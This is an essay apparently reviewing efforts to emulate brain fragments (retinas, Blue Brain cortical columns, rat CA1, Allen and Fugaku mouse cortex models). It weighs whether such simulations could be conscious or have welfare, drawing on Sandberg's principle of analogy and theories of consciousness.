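# Emulating isolated neural circuits and brain slices before whole brains

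## Why one would emulate parts of a brain before the whole

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain's workings into software closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would, and for the same reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned this idea into a technical programme in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They asked which problems researchers would have to solve, and in what order, before anyone could run a brain on a computer.

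To emulate a brain, researchers scan it, build a model from the scan and run the model. The scan begins while the animal is alive, when they record which neurons fire and when, using electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent signals from active cells. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section and trace every neuron through the stack. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The connectome doesn't show how strongly or how fast the cells act on one another, so researchers have to work that out from the recordings, which are still incomplete. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, cell by cell. The best efforts reached about 80% of the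 brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

The modeller then has to decide how much of each neuron to keep. The cheapest choice is the point neuron, which reduces the whole cell to a single voltage V. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version the voltage follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the resistance of the cell's membrane and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage settles. Input pushes V up, leakage pulls it back towards its resting value, and when V crosses a threshold the model registers a spike and resets. A compartmental model divides the cell's branches into segments with a voltage each, so that it matters where on the neuron an input lands. Hodgkin–Huxley equations add the ion channels, the pores in the membrane whose opening and closing produce the spike in the first place. One could go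 further down, to single molecules. How far down one has to go is an open empirical question, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as one.

### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them more sharply, following the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely produce a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was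 none.

The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation: the model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include diverse cell types, use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of neuronal spikes. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and its faithfulness must be measured separately. The threshold for a "whole brain" is 90% of the neurons in the full text, but 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the web edition.

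By either figure, a model of a fragment leaves out too many cells to be a minimal brain emulation, however detailed it is. A model of a slice can still emulate that slice, and this is the only sense in which one can emulate part of a brain.

The list also has no entry for neuromodulation, the slow, widespread chemical signalling (by acetylcholine, serotonin and the like) that changes how whole circuits respond, and this gap matters more for welfare. Plasticity, the rewiring of connections through use, is missing too, although the report's wider grading scale covers both. A model could therefore meet the 2025 minimum without anything that works like the switch between sleep and waking. Schons, who leads the project, sets a stricter standard in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, counting modulatory systems, some non-neuronal cells and plasticity as necessary and adding that no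 existing model has everything on that list.

### Being conscious without having a welfare

Consciousness here means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, such as pain or pleasure. Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues wrote about much the same thing, a capacity to feel pleasure, pain or distress, in a 2018 discussion of living human brain tissue in the laboratory. A system has a welfare if things can go better or worse for it from its own point of view.

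These can come apart. Suppose that a patch of visual cortex, when active, has a faint experience of a grey edge and nothing else. It does not enjoy the edge or mind it, and it has no wish for the edge to stay or go. This would be a conscious system, and its discovery would be a sensation, but it is hard to say what harming it would consist in. The welfare risk of running a fragment is thus a product of several uncertain quantities:

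welfare risk = P(conscious) × P(valence, if conscious) × how bad the experience would be

A fragment can score low on the whole product because any one of the terms is small.

The grey-edge argument assumes that welfare requires valence, which not everyone accepts. *AI rights will divide us* says many philosophers agree that sentience is necessary for moral status, but that some give weight to preferences or rationality. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) counts agency among the features relevant to welfare. On such views, a being that felt neither pleasure nor pain could still be harmed if someone thwarted its aims. A slice of cortex is unlikely to have aims, so this dispute matters less for fragments than for whole minds.

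### The case for starting with parts

The component-first approach is to build and test fragments separately (a retina, a slice of hippocampus, a column of cortex) and join them later. For mammals, the best scientific reason to do this is that the data already come in fragments. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain's volume, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is also one of the rare cases in which researchers recorded activity and mapped wiring in the same animal, the combination modellers most want. Nobody has comparable data for a whole mouse, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

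Emulating part of a brain also takes less memory. At the report's estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, 120,000 neurons need between 2 and 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. All 70 million neurons of a mouse need one to two terabytes. The cost of wiring diagrams used to be an even stronger reason to start with part of a brain, but it is weakening. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which put the human checking of a full mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole job at up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that automated tracing and better microscopy could bring this down to about five years and somewhere between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. If that is right, the cost of wiring diagrams will soon be a poor reason to stop at a cubic millimetre, though the shortage of recordings will remain.

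A model of part of a brain is also easier to test than a model of the whole. When a whole-brain model produces the wrong activity, the fault may lie in any of an enormous number of parameters, and passive recordings often don't determine a unique set of values for them. With a slice of living tissue in a dish, researchers can stimulate chosen neurons with light, record the response, and compare it with the model's response to the same stimulation. A model that passes such tests may still be wrong once it is connected to other models, which is a separate and serious problem.

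Despite these reasons, emulating parts first is not the field's preferred route. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small whole brains that researchers can measure almost completely: those of the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, similarly expects pond snails and fruit flies to come first and mice afterwards. Going species by species is quite a different plan for welfare, because even a small emulated fly brain is a complete animal's brain, with whatever a fly needs to feel something, if flies feel anything. A column of mouse cortex may have nearly as many neurons but lack most of what a mouse needs to feel anything.

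One reason to start with parts is the welfare of the emulation. If experience depends on several systems working together, a fragment that lacks some of them has no experience, and researchers can learn from it without hurting anyone. The question of whether an emulation could be hurt would arise only when they started to join fragments together, and they could choose when to do that.

No one seems to have argued at length for emulating parts first as a welfare measure. The literature on the ethics of emulation is mostly about what people would owe to a finished emulation, or whether they should make one at all. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, places the existing proposals on a range from Thomas Metzinger's outright ban on research into artificial consciousness to John Basl's milder safeguards, and emulating parts first would belong near the mild end. Koene (2025), in *From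 Structure to Self*, raises a problem that this approach might ease. Modellers who select among imperfect emulations discard the failures, and if those are whole brains, they may be discarding someone. The most similar proposal is probably Sandberg's idea of virtual painkillers. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggested that the makers of an emulated animal could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, whereas emulating parts first would leave out most of the brain.

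### Sandberg's principle and the living slice

Somebody still has to decide how to treat a fragment while its status is uncertain. The best-known rule for such cases is the "principle of analogy" that Sandberg (2014) proposes for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. Under this principle, one should assume that an emulated system could "have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it correspondingly. If it is wrong to pinch a laboratory rat's tail for no good reason, one should presume that it is also wrong to do this to an emulated rat.

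The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat the emulated rat worse than the real one, without assuming that the emulation feels pain. Evidence can meet that burden. Sandberg told Ars Technica that if an emulation's internal electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, that would suggest the model was not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also count against consciousness, but Sandberg found that case more worrying because the model would be getting closer to the real thing.

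The principle gives an emulation whatever standard of protection already applies to the original, however low. Even strict laboratory rules place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, so an emulated worm would have very little protection.

Sandberg framed the rule for animals, but its wording covers "any emulated system", which includes a slice. The original in that case is a piece of living tissue, and Farahany and Greely describe how it is treated. Surgeons treating epilepsy or cancer remove a piece of cortex or hippocampus, typically about the size of a sugar cube, and researchers cut it into slices that they can keep working for weeks. Regulations cover how they obtain, store, share and identify the tissue. These rules protect the donor and don't restrict experiments for the sake of the slice itself, which the laboratory later disposes of like any other tissue. By analogy,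 a simulated slice would deserve almost no protection for its own sake.

As a description of present practice this is correct. As a moral argument it has a weakness at each end.

Nobody has settled the moral status of living brain slices. Farahany and Greely call the possibility of consciousness in such tissue "extremely remote" because it receives no sensory input, cannot communicate with the rest of the brain and cannot produce movement. That is a sensible guess, and probably correct for a thin slice, but no measurement supports it. Their article also warns that the signs of consciousness doctors read from an adult's brain waves may not carry over to experimental tissue. Some researchers think that a large enough piece of cortex could stay conscious even with no input or output, so isolation alone does not settle the question. In an interview for Science News' *Living brain tissue experiments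 raise new kinds of ethical questions*, the neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger asked, "How much brain do you take before you freak out?" Current rules don't answer this question, so an analogy with living slices cannot settle the moral status of emulated ones.

A living brain slice is an easy ethical case because it is small and dies within weeks. A simulated slice doesn't have these limits. Software has no natural lifespan, and emulations can be, as Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, "instantiated several times, stopped, deleted, restored from backups and so on". Suppose a given simulated slice has a one-in-a-million chance of having bad experiences. Hardly anyone would worry about running one slice for ten minutes. If a laboratory runs a million identical copies, the expected number that suffer is one, but that average is misleading because identical copies would either all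 suffer or all be fine. Almost certainly none of them suffers, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them do. Hardware limits how much anyone can run very large models, but not a fragment that fits on a laptop. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed, Schons notes, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

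The analogy is weakest when emulated parts are joined. If a modeller connects a simulated hippocampus to a simulated patch of visual cortex, and both to a crude stand-in for the brainstem, the result is larger than a slice but smaller than a whole mouse brain, and it may have no living original. Sandberg's principle relies on comparing an emulation with its living counterpart, so without one the question becomes which additions matter.

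The three most plausible candidates are an arousal system, thalamocortical loops and a body. An arousal system, the set of nuclei in and around the brainstem that switches the brain between sleep and waking, would give the fragment something like a waking state. Thalamocortical loops, the two-way circuits between the cortex and a central relay structure called the thalamus, would let activity circulate across regions that otherwise run separately. A body, real or virtual, would let what the model does affect what it senses next, and would give it something to keep in working order. Present models mostly lack these features. Zanichelli and colleagues found that modellers still largely omit neuromodulation and do not yet routinely connect their models to a body and an environment. The field aims to fix both omissions.

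## What simulated retinas, cortical columns and hippocampi contain

Researchers have simulated fragments ranging from a patch of retina to the whole cortex of a mouse. Three questions matter more for welfare than the number of neurons, which press coverage usually leads with: whether activity can circulate in the model, whether use changes the model, and whether any signal in it could make things go well or badly for it.

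### Retinas

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways and a short way back, which helps the retina pick out edges and adjust to changes in contrast. In mammals, the retina receives almost no signals from the brain.

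*Virtual Retina* (Wohrer and Kornprobst, 2009) simulates the known stages of the retinal circuit. It has a filter for the outer layer, a feedback step at the bipolar cells that lowers the gain when contrast rises, and a spike generator for each ganglion cell. The program converts video into spike trains for up to 100,000 cells, and it reproduced measurements from single ganglion cells in cats. Biophysical models also include each cell's branches and ion channels, but they usually cover a few cells or a small patch of retina.

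The other way is to train a model on recordings from the retina. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2016) trained an artificial neural network on spikes recorded from salamander ganglion cells while the retina viewed natural scenes and random noise. The network predicted new responses better than the standard statistical models did. It is a simulation in the strict sense, because its design did not specify what the retina's inner cells do. But when Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the method again in 2023, they found that units inside the trained network behaved much like living interneurons whose recordings they had not used in training. A simulation can evidently come to share some of the original's internal causes without being designed to.

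Once built, these models don't learn. They also generally leave out neuromodulation by the small population of dopamine-releasing cells in the retina that help it adjust between night and day.

### The Blue Brain Project's cortex

The Blue Brain Project began in Lausanne in 2005 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It first set out to simulate a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about two millimetres deep, from the part of a two-week-old rat's brain that handles touch. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) described an early version of the simulation with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses that divided each neuron into some 400 compartments.

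Markram and colleagues published the mature version in 2015. It has 31,346 neurons and about 37 million synapses, according to *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, a later study that used the same column. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* adds that the neurons come in 55 shapes. An algorithm generated the wiring by packing reconstructed neurons into the volume, finding the places where an axon passed close to another cell, and keeping enough of these contacts to match known averages. The column is therefore typical of young rats rather than a copy of one rat's wiring. When the team changed the simulated calcium level, which affects how reliably synapses transmit, the activity moved between a synchronised and a desynchronised state.

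The successor is about 140 times larger. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight neighbouring areas of touch cortex. The companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, gives 14.2 billion synapses because it also counts connections from outside. The neurons are again compartmental models with ion channels. Repeated use briefly weakens or strengthens their synapses, as it does in real ones, but causes no lasting change.

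Isbister and colleagues tested the model by repeating five laboratory experiments in it, two of which they used for calibration. In the simplest, they fed in the thalamic spikes that follow the flick of a single whisker. Of the 72 combinations of settings they tried, 21 gave responses that rose and decayed roughly as they do in a living rat. In another, they copied an experiment in which researchers had used light to silence cells in layer 4 of the cortex and seen a weaker response in the layers above. The original experiment couldn't show whether layer 4 acts on those layers directly. When Isbister and colleagues cut only the direct connections in the model, the response weakened by almost the same amount, which suggests that layer 4 does act on them directly. Other results matched less well. For example, one class of inhibitory neuron that responds selectively to contrast in living mice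 showed no robust selectivity in the model.

They ran some of these simulations for 50 seconds of brain time. Two details bear on welfare. The settings that best matched anaesthetised animals had lower firing rates and less noise in the background input than those that best matched awake ones, so the model has something like an anaesthetised regime and an awake regime, but the modeller has to choose between them before the run starts. When a few settings were pushed too far, the whole network fired in all-or-nothing bursts, which Isbister and colleagues say may be characteristic of epilepsy. This is the kind of seizure-like activity that worried Sandberg.

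The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024 without producing a whole rodent brain at this level of detail, although Lehrer reported in 2008 that Markram expected a complete rat brain within two years and planned to put it in a robot. Isbister and colleagues publicly released their software and a seven-column piece of their simulated cortex, and the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit successor, offers Blue Brain's models and tools to other researchers. This matters for welfare because the original team no longer decides what people add to the models. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, have already studied lasting synaptic change in simulated cortex of this kind.

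### The hippocampus

The hippocampus is a curved structure under the cortex that animals need for forming memories and finding their way. Its CA1 region provides most of its output. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-size model of the CA1 of one hemisphere, with 456,380 compartmental neurons. About 821 million synapses connect these neurons. Over nine billion more bring signals from the neighbouring region CA3, so 92% of the synapses in the model carry input from outside CA1.

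Unlike most simulated fragments, this one includes a neuromodulator, acetylcholine. Romani and colleagues used slice experiments to work out how much a given dose excites each type of neuron and weakens the synapses, then applied both effects across the network. Low doses raised the neurons' voltages without making them fire more. At 100 to 200 micromolar, the neurons began to fire together in waves of 8 to 16 cycles per second, and at higher doses the waves lost power. It is unclear whether living tissue does the same, because the experiments available for comparison used different methods.

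Their main test was the theta rhythm, a wave of 4 to 12 cycles per second that passes through a rat's hippocampus when the animal runs or dreams. *Interneuronal mechanisms of hippocampal theta oscillations in a full-scale model* described an earlier model of 338,740 cells, which produced a robust theta rhythm when driven by 454,700 artificial cells firing at random. Romani and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Random input gave them irregular, faster waves, and steady stimulation gave only a variable, intermittent theta. They got a regular rhythm when they supplied one from outside, either from CA3 or from the medial septum, a small nucleus that paces the hippocampus. The septal input gave the more lifelike result, with several cell types firing at about the right point in the wave.

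The best model of CA1 depends on other structures for the rhythm CA1 is known for. It also can't store memories. Romani and colleagues explain that the model would need a second input pathway, realistic signals from a running animal, and long-term plasticity to produce place cells, the neurons that fire when a rat is in a certain spot.

### Visual cortex, built and learned

The Allen Institute in Seattle has modelled a column of mouse primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, 2020). The model has about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 in the centre are compartmental, and a ring of simpler point neurons surrounds them so that they aren't at the edge of the model. A model of the visual thalamus converts images and films into input spikes. The synapses have fixed strengths, and there is no neuromodulation. In short trials with moving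 gratings, the model produced realistic firing rates and reproduced many neurons' preference for edges at a particular angle or moving in a particular direction.

The modellers achieved this partly by adjusting connection strengths until the firing rates were right. In their own model, Isbister and colleagues instead set each synapse's strength from measurements on pairs of cells and left only ten parameters free, all describing external input. They also note that the Allen model settles into a single state of activity, whereas theirs has a range of states.

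The "digital twin" from the MICrONS project is a different kind of model. MICrONS mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice watching films. The network uses the film and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed to predict how strongly each recorded neuron will respond. After training on natural films, it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were not in its training data. For the MICrONS mouse, the network's learned description of each neuron helped to predict the cell's anatomical type.

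Although the twin is accurate, it contains no simulated biological neurons or synapses. Its designers chose an architecture with recurrent connections rather than copying the connections from a mouse. In this report's terms it is a simulation of visual cortex, so Sandberg's principle of analogy barely applies to it. For questions about its welfare, the sensible comparison is with other video-processing networks of the same size.

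### A whole mouse cortex

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the institute, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, uses a "perisomatic" neuron model, which puts the active ion channels around the cell body and treats the branches as passive cable. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds.

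The Fugaku team's achievement was simulating a whole cortex with detailed neurons at a usable speed. The large number of neurons was not new. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier mouse-scale model with 8 million much simpler neurons and 6,300 synapses on each, or about 50 billion synapses in total, nearly twice as many as on Fugaku. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses, and wiring inferred from brain scans that cannot show individual synapses.

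It is much harder to say what the Fugaku model reproduced. The institute's video shows the cortex at rest, and the announcement presents the run as a technical milestone. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate, and that this one lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators, and detailed sensory input. Zanichelli and colleagues found the same imbalance across 12 landmark simulations, which did well on connectivity and badly on tests against behaviour.

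### What the modellers say about consciousness

Markram has made the boldest claims. When Lehrer asked whether a simulated brain would be self-conscious, Markram answered that a brain built correctly would do everything. On this view, consciousness is a huge amount of information passing between brain cells, so a precise enough model should have it too. Markram also allowed that a scaled-up model might not be conscious, and thought this would be at least as interesting, because researchers could then ask what was missing. Lehrer later admitted to inventing quotations in a book, so Markram's exact words are less certain than the general view. The claim was about a future whole brain, and Markram did not say that the column was conscious.

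Others have said much less. Isbister and colleagues list perception among the complex questions their model may one day help with. The Allen Institute's announcement of the Fugaku run lists "understanding cognition and consciousness" as a possible use. The institute's [2026 article on human brain simulation](#) mentions only that scientists must consider the ethics of emulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave consciousness out of their technical report, though they add in their summary that ethical constraints grow as the brains get larger.

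The Allen Institute's hope is hard to reconcile with this silence, because a simulated cortex realistic enough for us to learn from it how consciousness arises would also be realistic enough for someone to ask whether it was conscious. No one on the project seems to think the present model is anywhere near that point, and its missing parts support that view.

### Absent from the tissue, or left out of the model

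Theories of consciousness differ on which features matter. Recurrent processing theory emphasises signals that loop back within sensory cortex. Global workspace theory requires broadcast, in which one piece of information becomes available to many specialised systems at once. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) collects such features into a checklist for AI systems and adds agency, meaning that a system learns from feedback and pursues goals. To assess welfare, one would also want to know about arousal and about valence or reward.

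A simulated fragment can lack one of these features for two reasons. In the table, "absent" means that living tissue cut out of the brain would also lack the feature, because the machinery for it is elsewhere. "Left out" means that the modellers omitted something the living tissue has, either the feature itself or the receptors and synapses through which the rest of the brain supplies it.

| Fragment | Recurrence | Global broadcast | Sleep and wake | Valence or reward | Learning | A goal |
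|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Slight | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rat touch cortex (Blue Brain) | Present | Absent | Regime set by hand | Left out | Left out, later studied | Absent |
| Rat CA1 | Present, mainly through inhibitory cells | Absent | Acetylcholine set by hand | Left out | Left out | Absent |
| Mouse visual cortex (Allen) | Present | Absent | Left out | Left out | Left out | Absent |
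| Mouse visual cortex (digital twin) | Present, but not copied from the mouse | Absent | Pupil size and running speed as inputs | Left out | During training only | Absent |
| Whole mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Present within and between regions | Wiring present, broadcast not shown | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Some entries are debatable. A retina adapts to bright light within minutes, which one could call learning, though it leaves little lasting trace. The whole cortex is marked "left out" under goals because frontal areas of a living mouse's cortex help it pursue things, and the model includes those areas but no goals for them to serve.

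The two kinds of gap have to be filled in different ways. Giving a retina a goal would require attaching most of a brain to it, while giving the Fugaku cortex plasticity or neuromodulators requires writing more code and finding the data. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the team could already try approximations of the missing features, now that the simulation works. An ethics committee that cleared the 2025 model because it had no neuromodulation would therefore have to review the next release.

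### Why the retina is the easy case

The retina gives the least cause for concern of all these fragments. People who go blind in adulthood because their retinas fail usually still dream in pictures and can imagine a face. People born blind also dream, mostly in sounds, touch and movement. Experience, including visual experience, can therefore occur without a working retina.

When a stroke destroys a person's primary visual cortex, the retinas keep working, but the person reports seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field. Some of these patients can still point to objects there when asked to guess, an ability called blindsight. Retinal activity alone does not seem to be enough for seeing, or at least for seeing that the person can report.

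This leaves open the possibility that the retina has a faint experience of its own, which the rest of the brain neither needs nor registers. Patients' reports couldn't rule this out, because the retina can't report anything. Any argument against it has to rest on the retina's structure. Signals mostly pass through it once, in one direction, and the table shows almost nothing else that could count as evidence of experience under any theory. Even if the retina did have some experience, nothing in it seems capable of making that experience unpleasant.

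The same argument fails for the cortex. A person can lose both retinas and stay fully conscious, but on most theories nobody could stay fully conscious after losing all their cortical columns. Surgeons can remove a column's worth of tissue from almost anywhere in the cortex, and the person stays conscious. This shows that people can do without almost any single column, but it is little evidence about whether columns are the kind of thing that experience is made of.

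A column also has dense recurrent wiring, which the retina mostly lacks. Someone who believed that any amount of recurrence was sufficient for consciousness would have to take seriously the possibility that the Blue Brain column is conscious. Most recurrent processing theorists mean feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones, and a single column contains only one level of that hierarchy. The 2026 model joins eight areas, so it comes a little closer to what they describe.

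Touch cortex raises a particular worry because it is also involved in pain, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnosis to change how unpleasant volunteers found painfully hot water, without changing how intense it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the brain's inner surface, changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in touch cortex did not. A simulated patch of touch cortex that responded to a burn would therefore probably encode its location and intensity but not its unpleasantness.

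The 2025 model of the whole mouse cortex includes the cingulate and the frontal and parietal areas that workspace theorists consider most important, wired to the sensory areas that would feed them. On a theory that locates consciousness entirely in the cortex, the model has most of the necessary anatomy in some form. The estimate is still low because the model has no working arousal, reward or learning, receives no detailed input from the senses, and was shown only at rest. It lacks a thalamus and brainstem because the team set out to model only the cortex. Arkhipov says their long-term goal is to model the entire brain, which in a mouse means another 60 million neurons.

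## What feeds a circuit once it is cut out, and whether running it in software counts

When Isbister and colleagues first ran their 2026 model of rat touch cortex, it showed no activity. Most of the excitatory synapses that drive neurons in touch cortex come from other parts of the brain, which the model did not include. The team estimated that the full model was missing about two synapses for every one it contained, and that a seven-column piece of it was missing about seven for every one, or roughly seven-eighths of the synapses its neurons would have in an animal.

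When a circuit is modelled in isolation, the modeller has to decide how to replace the inputs it received from the rest of the brain. The modeller can leave those inputs silent, feed in random background activity, replay inputs recorded from an animal, or connect the circuit to another model that runs at the same time.

### Silence, noise, recordings and live links

Without input, an emulated circuit usually stays inactive, because most model neurons never reach their firing threshold. On most theories of consciousness, a circuit in this state feels nothing, though integrated information theory is an exception.

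Random background is the usual remedy. Isbister and colleagues gave each neuron a fluctuating input conductance g, which follows what mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

dg = −(g − μ)/τ · dt + σ√(2/τ) · dW

Here dW is a random kick, μ is the average that g keeps returning to, σ is how far g typically strays from it and τ is how long g takes to return. When every neuron had the same μ and σ, some populations fired heavily while others stayed silent, or the whole network burst at once. So the team tuned nine populations separately, until each fired at a chosen fraction of its rate in a living animal. The populations missing the most synapses needed the most input, which is some evidence that the noise replaces the input those synapses would have supplied.

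The noise carries no information about the world. It is also independent from neuron to neuron, as *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* notes of the same method, so any coordination in the firing must come from the circuit's own wiring. Isbister and colleagues measured how much the wiring contributed by disconnecting the neurons from one another, leaving the noise on and comparing the firing rates. The wiring contributed most in the deep layers. The same comparison would be useful for assessing welfare, because if a fragment's neurons fire much the same way when disconnected, there is little reason to think that anything is circulating among them.

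Other modellers use random spikes instead of a random conductance. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* modelled the part of the thalamus that handles touch, replacing the missing touch signals with random spikes at 25 per second and the missing cortical signals with random spikes at 4 per second. The modellers started from published rates and adjusted them until the activity looked plausible.

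Recorded inputs have the timing of real events. In the whisker test, Isbister and colleagues activated between 5% and 15% of the thalamic fibres that enter the central column, and drew each fibre's spike time from recordings of the thalamus in living animals. But the simulated cortex cannot change these inputs, whereas the cortex in an animal sends signals back to the thalamus and so affects what it receives next.

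Only a live link lets the fragment affect its own input. *Multiscale co-simulation design pattern for neuroscience applications* describes a simulation of the hippocampal region CA1 embedded in a model of the whole mouse brain. CA1 is simulated as individual spiking neurons, while every other region is reduced to averages such as its mean firing rate. CA1 showed one of three patterns of activity, depending on the settings. A fragment with a live link is no longer isolated, so any judgement about its welfare has to cover both models together.

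### How calcium moves the Blue Brain column between two states

Blue Brain's modellers also have to set the chemical conditions around the neurons. One setting is the concentration of calcium outside the cells. With less calcium, synapses fail more often. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* explains that excitatory synapses are more sensitive to this than inhibitory ones, so lowering the calcium tips the balance towards inhibition. The other setting is a steady current that depolarises each neuron (raises its voltage towards the firing threshold).

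Experimenters typically keep slices of cortex in fluid with about 2 millimolar calcium, roughly twice the level in a living brain. At 2 millimolar, the simulated column produced slow bursts, about one a second, that spread across its layers. A spike in as few as four thalamic fibres could set off a burst that spread through seven columns. When the team lowered the calcium, the bursts disappeared, the neurons fired irregularly and mostly out of step, and the response to a few thalamic spikes stayed small and local. The change happened abruptly, just above 1.25 millimolar. Real slices changed in the same way when the team lowered their calcium.

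The result doesn't depend on one group's software or on whether the model includes a thalamus. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* reports the same transition in a separate implementation when the modellers reduced calcium from 2.0 to 1.2 millimolar, with or without a simulated thalamus attached.

Calling the desynchronised column awake would be a mistake, because the modeller sets its state by hand. Papers also differ on what the depolarising current represents. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* treats it as a stand-in for effects such as those of the missing neuromodulators, while *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* uses a similar current to represent potassium outside the cells. In a living animal, neuromodulators rise and fall and act differently on different cells, but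 here a constant replaces them.

Still, the settings matter for Sandberg's principle of analogy. The argument that a simulated slice is harmless because a living slice is harmless depends on the calcium level, since below the transition the simulated slice no longer behaves like an ordinary slice in a dish.

### Replaying the neurons themselves

Suppose someone recorded the voltage of every neuron in a circuit, along with the inputs, and played the recording back into the same neurons. Each neuron would do exactly what it did before. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) use this idea in *Does neural computation feel like something?* to argue against computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if it performs the right computation, whatever it is made of.

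They simulated an artificial subject with two input nodes and five cortical neurons, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Green light switches on both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, and one neuron fires. The five neurons stand in for whatever computation the reader thinks is enough for consciousness.

1. Show the subject a green light and record every neuron's voltage.
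2. Attach a voltage clamp to each neuron. This device compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current whenever the two differ. With no light at all, the clamps make up for the missing input and the neurons repeat the recorded activity.
3. Show a red light while the clamps replay green. The clamps add what the second input node would have supplied, and all five neurons fire. The network now follows a single course whatever the light, so by the functionalist's own definition it has stopped doing the original computation.
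4. Show a green light while the clamps replay green. The neurons follow the recording unaided, so the clamps inject nothing. Every spike, and every effect of one neuron on another, is the same as it would be without the clamps.
5. If the light had been red, however, the clamps would have intervened. The computation is therefore just as degenerate in step 4 as in step 3, and a functionalist has to say that switching on a device that does nothing can change or abolish the subject's experience.

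The clamps in step 4 remove only the network's counterfactual responses, the ones it would have given to lights that nobody showed it. Gidon and colleagues find it paradoxical that experience should depend on those responses, and conclude that computation probably isn't what makes a brain conscious.

Gidon and colleagues argue that replaying only the activity of a circuit's input nodes leaves its computation intact. They compare this to a person wearing green glasses, who receives green input whatever she looks at but whose brain could still respond to red. The whisker experiments replayed recorded thalamic spikes but left the cortical neurons free to respond, as the experiment with layer 4 showed. A functionalist therefore has no reason to think such a fragment is less likely to be conscious because its input is recorded.

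A saved file of the fragment's own voltages is more like the film. Playing it back doesn't perform the computation again, as rerunning the simulation from the same starting point would. If a modeller replaces only the simulated thalamus with a recording of it, the cortex goes on computing, but the loop between the two is gone. On a theory that experience occurs in that loop, this would be a loss even if every cortical neuron fired exactly as before.

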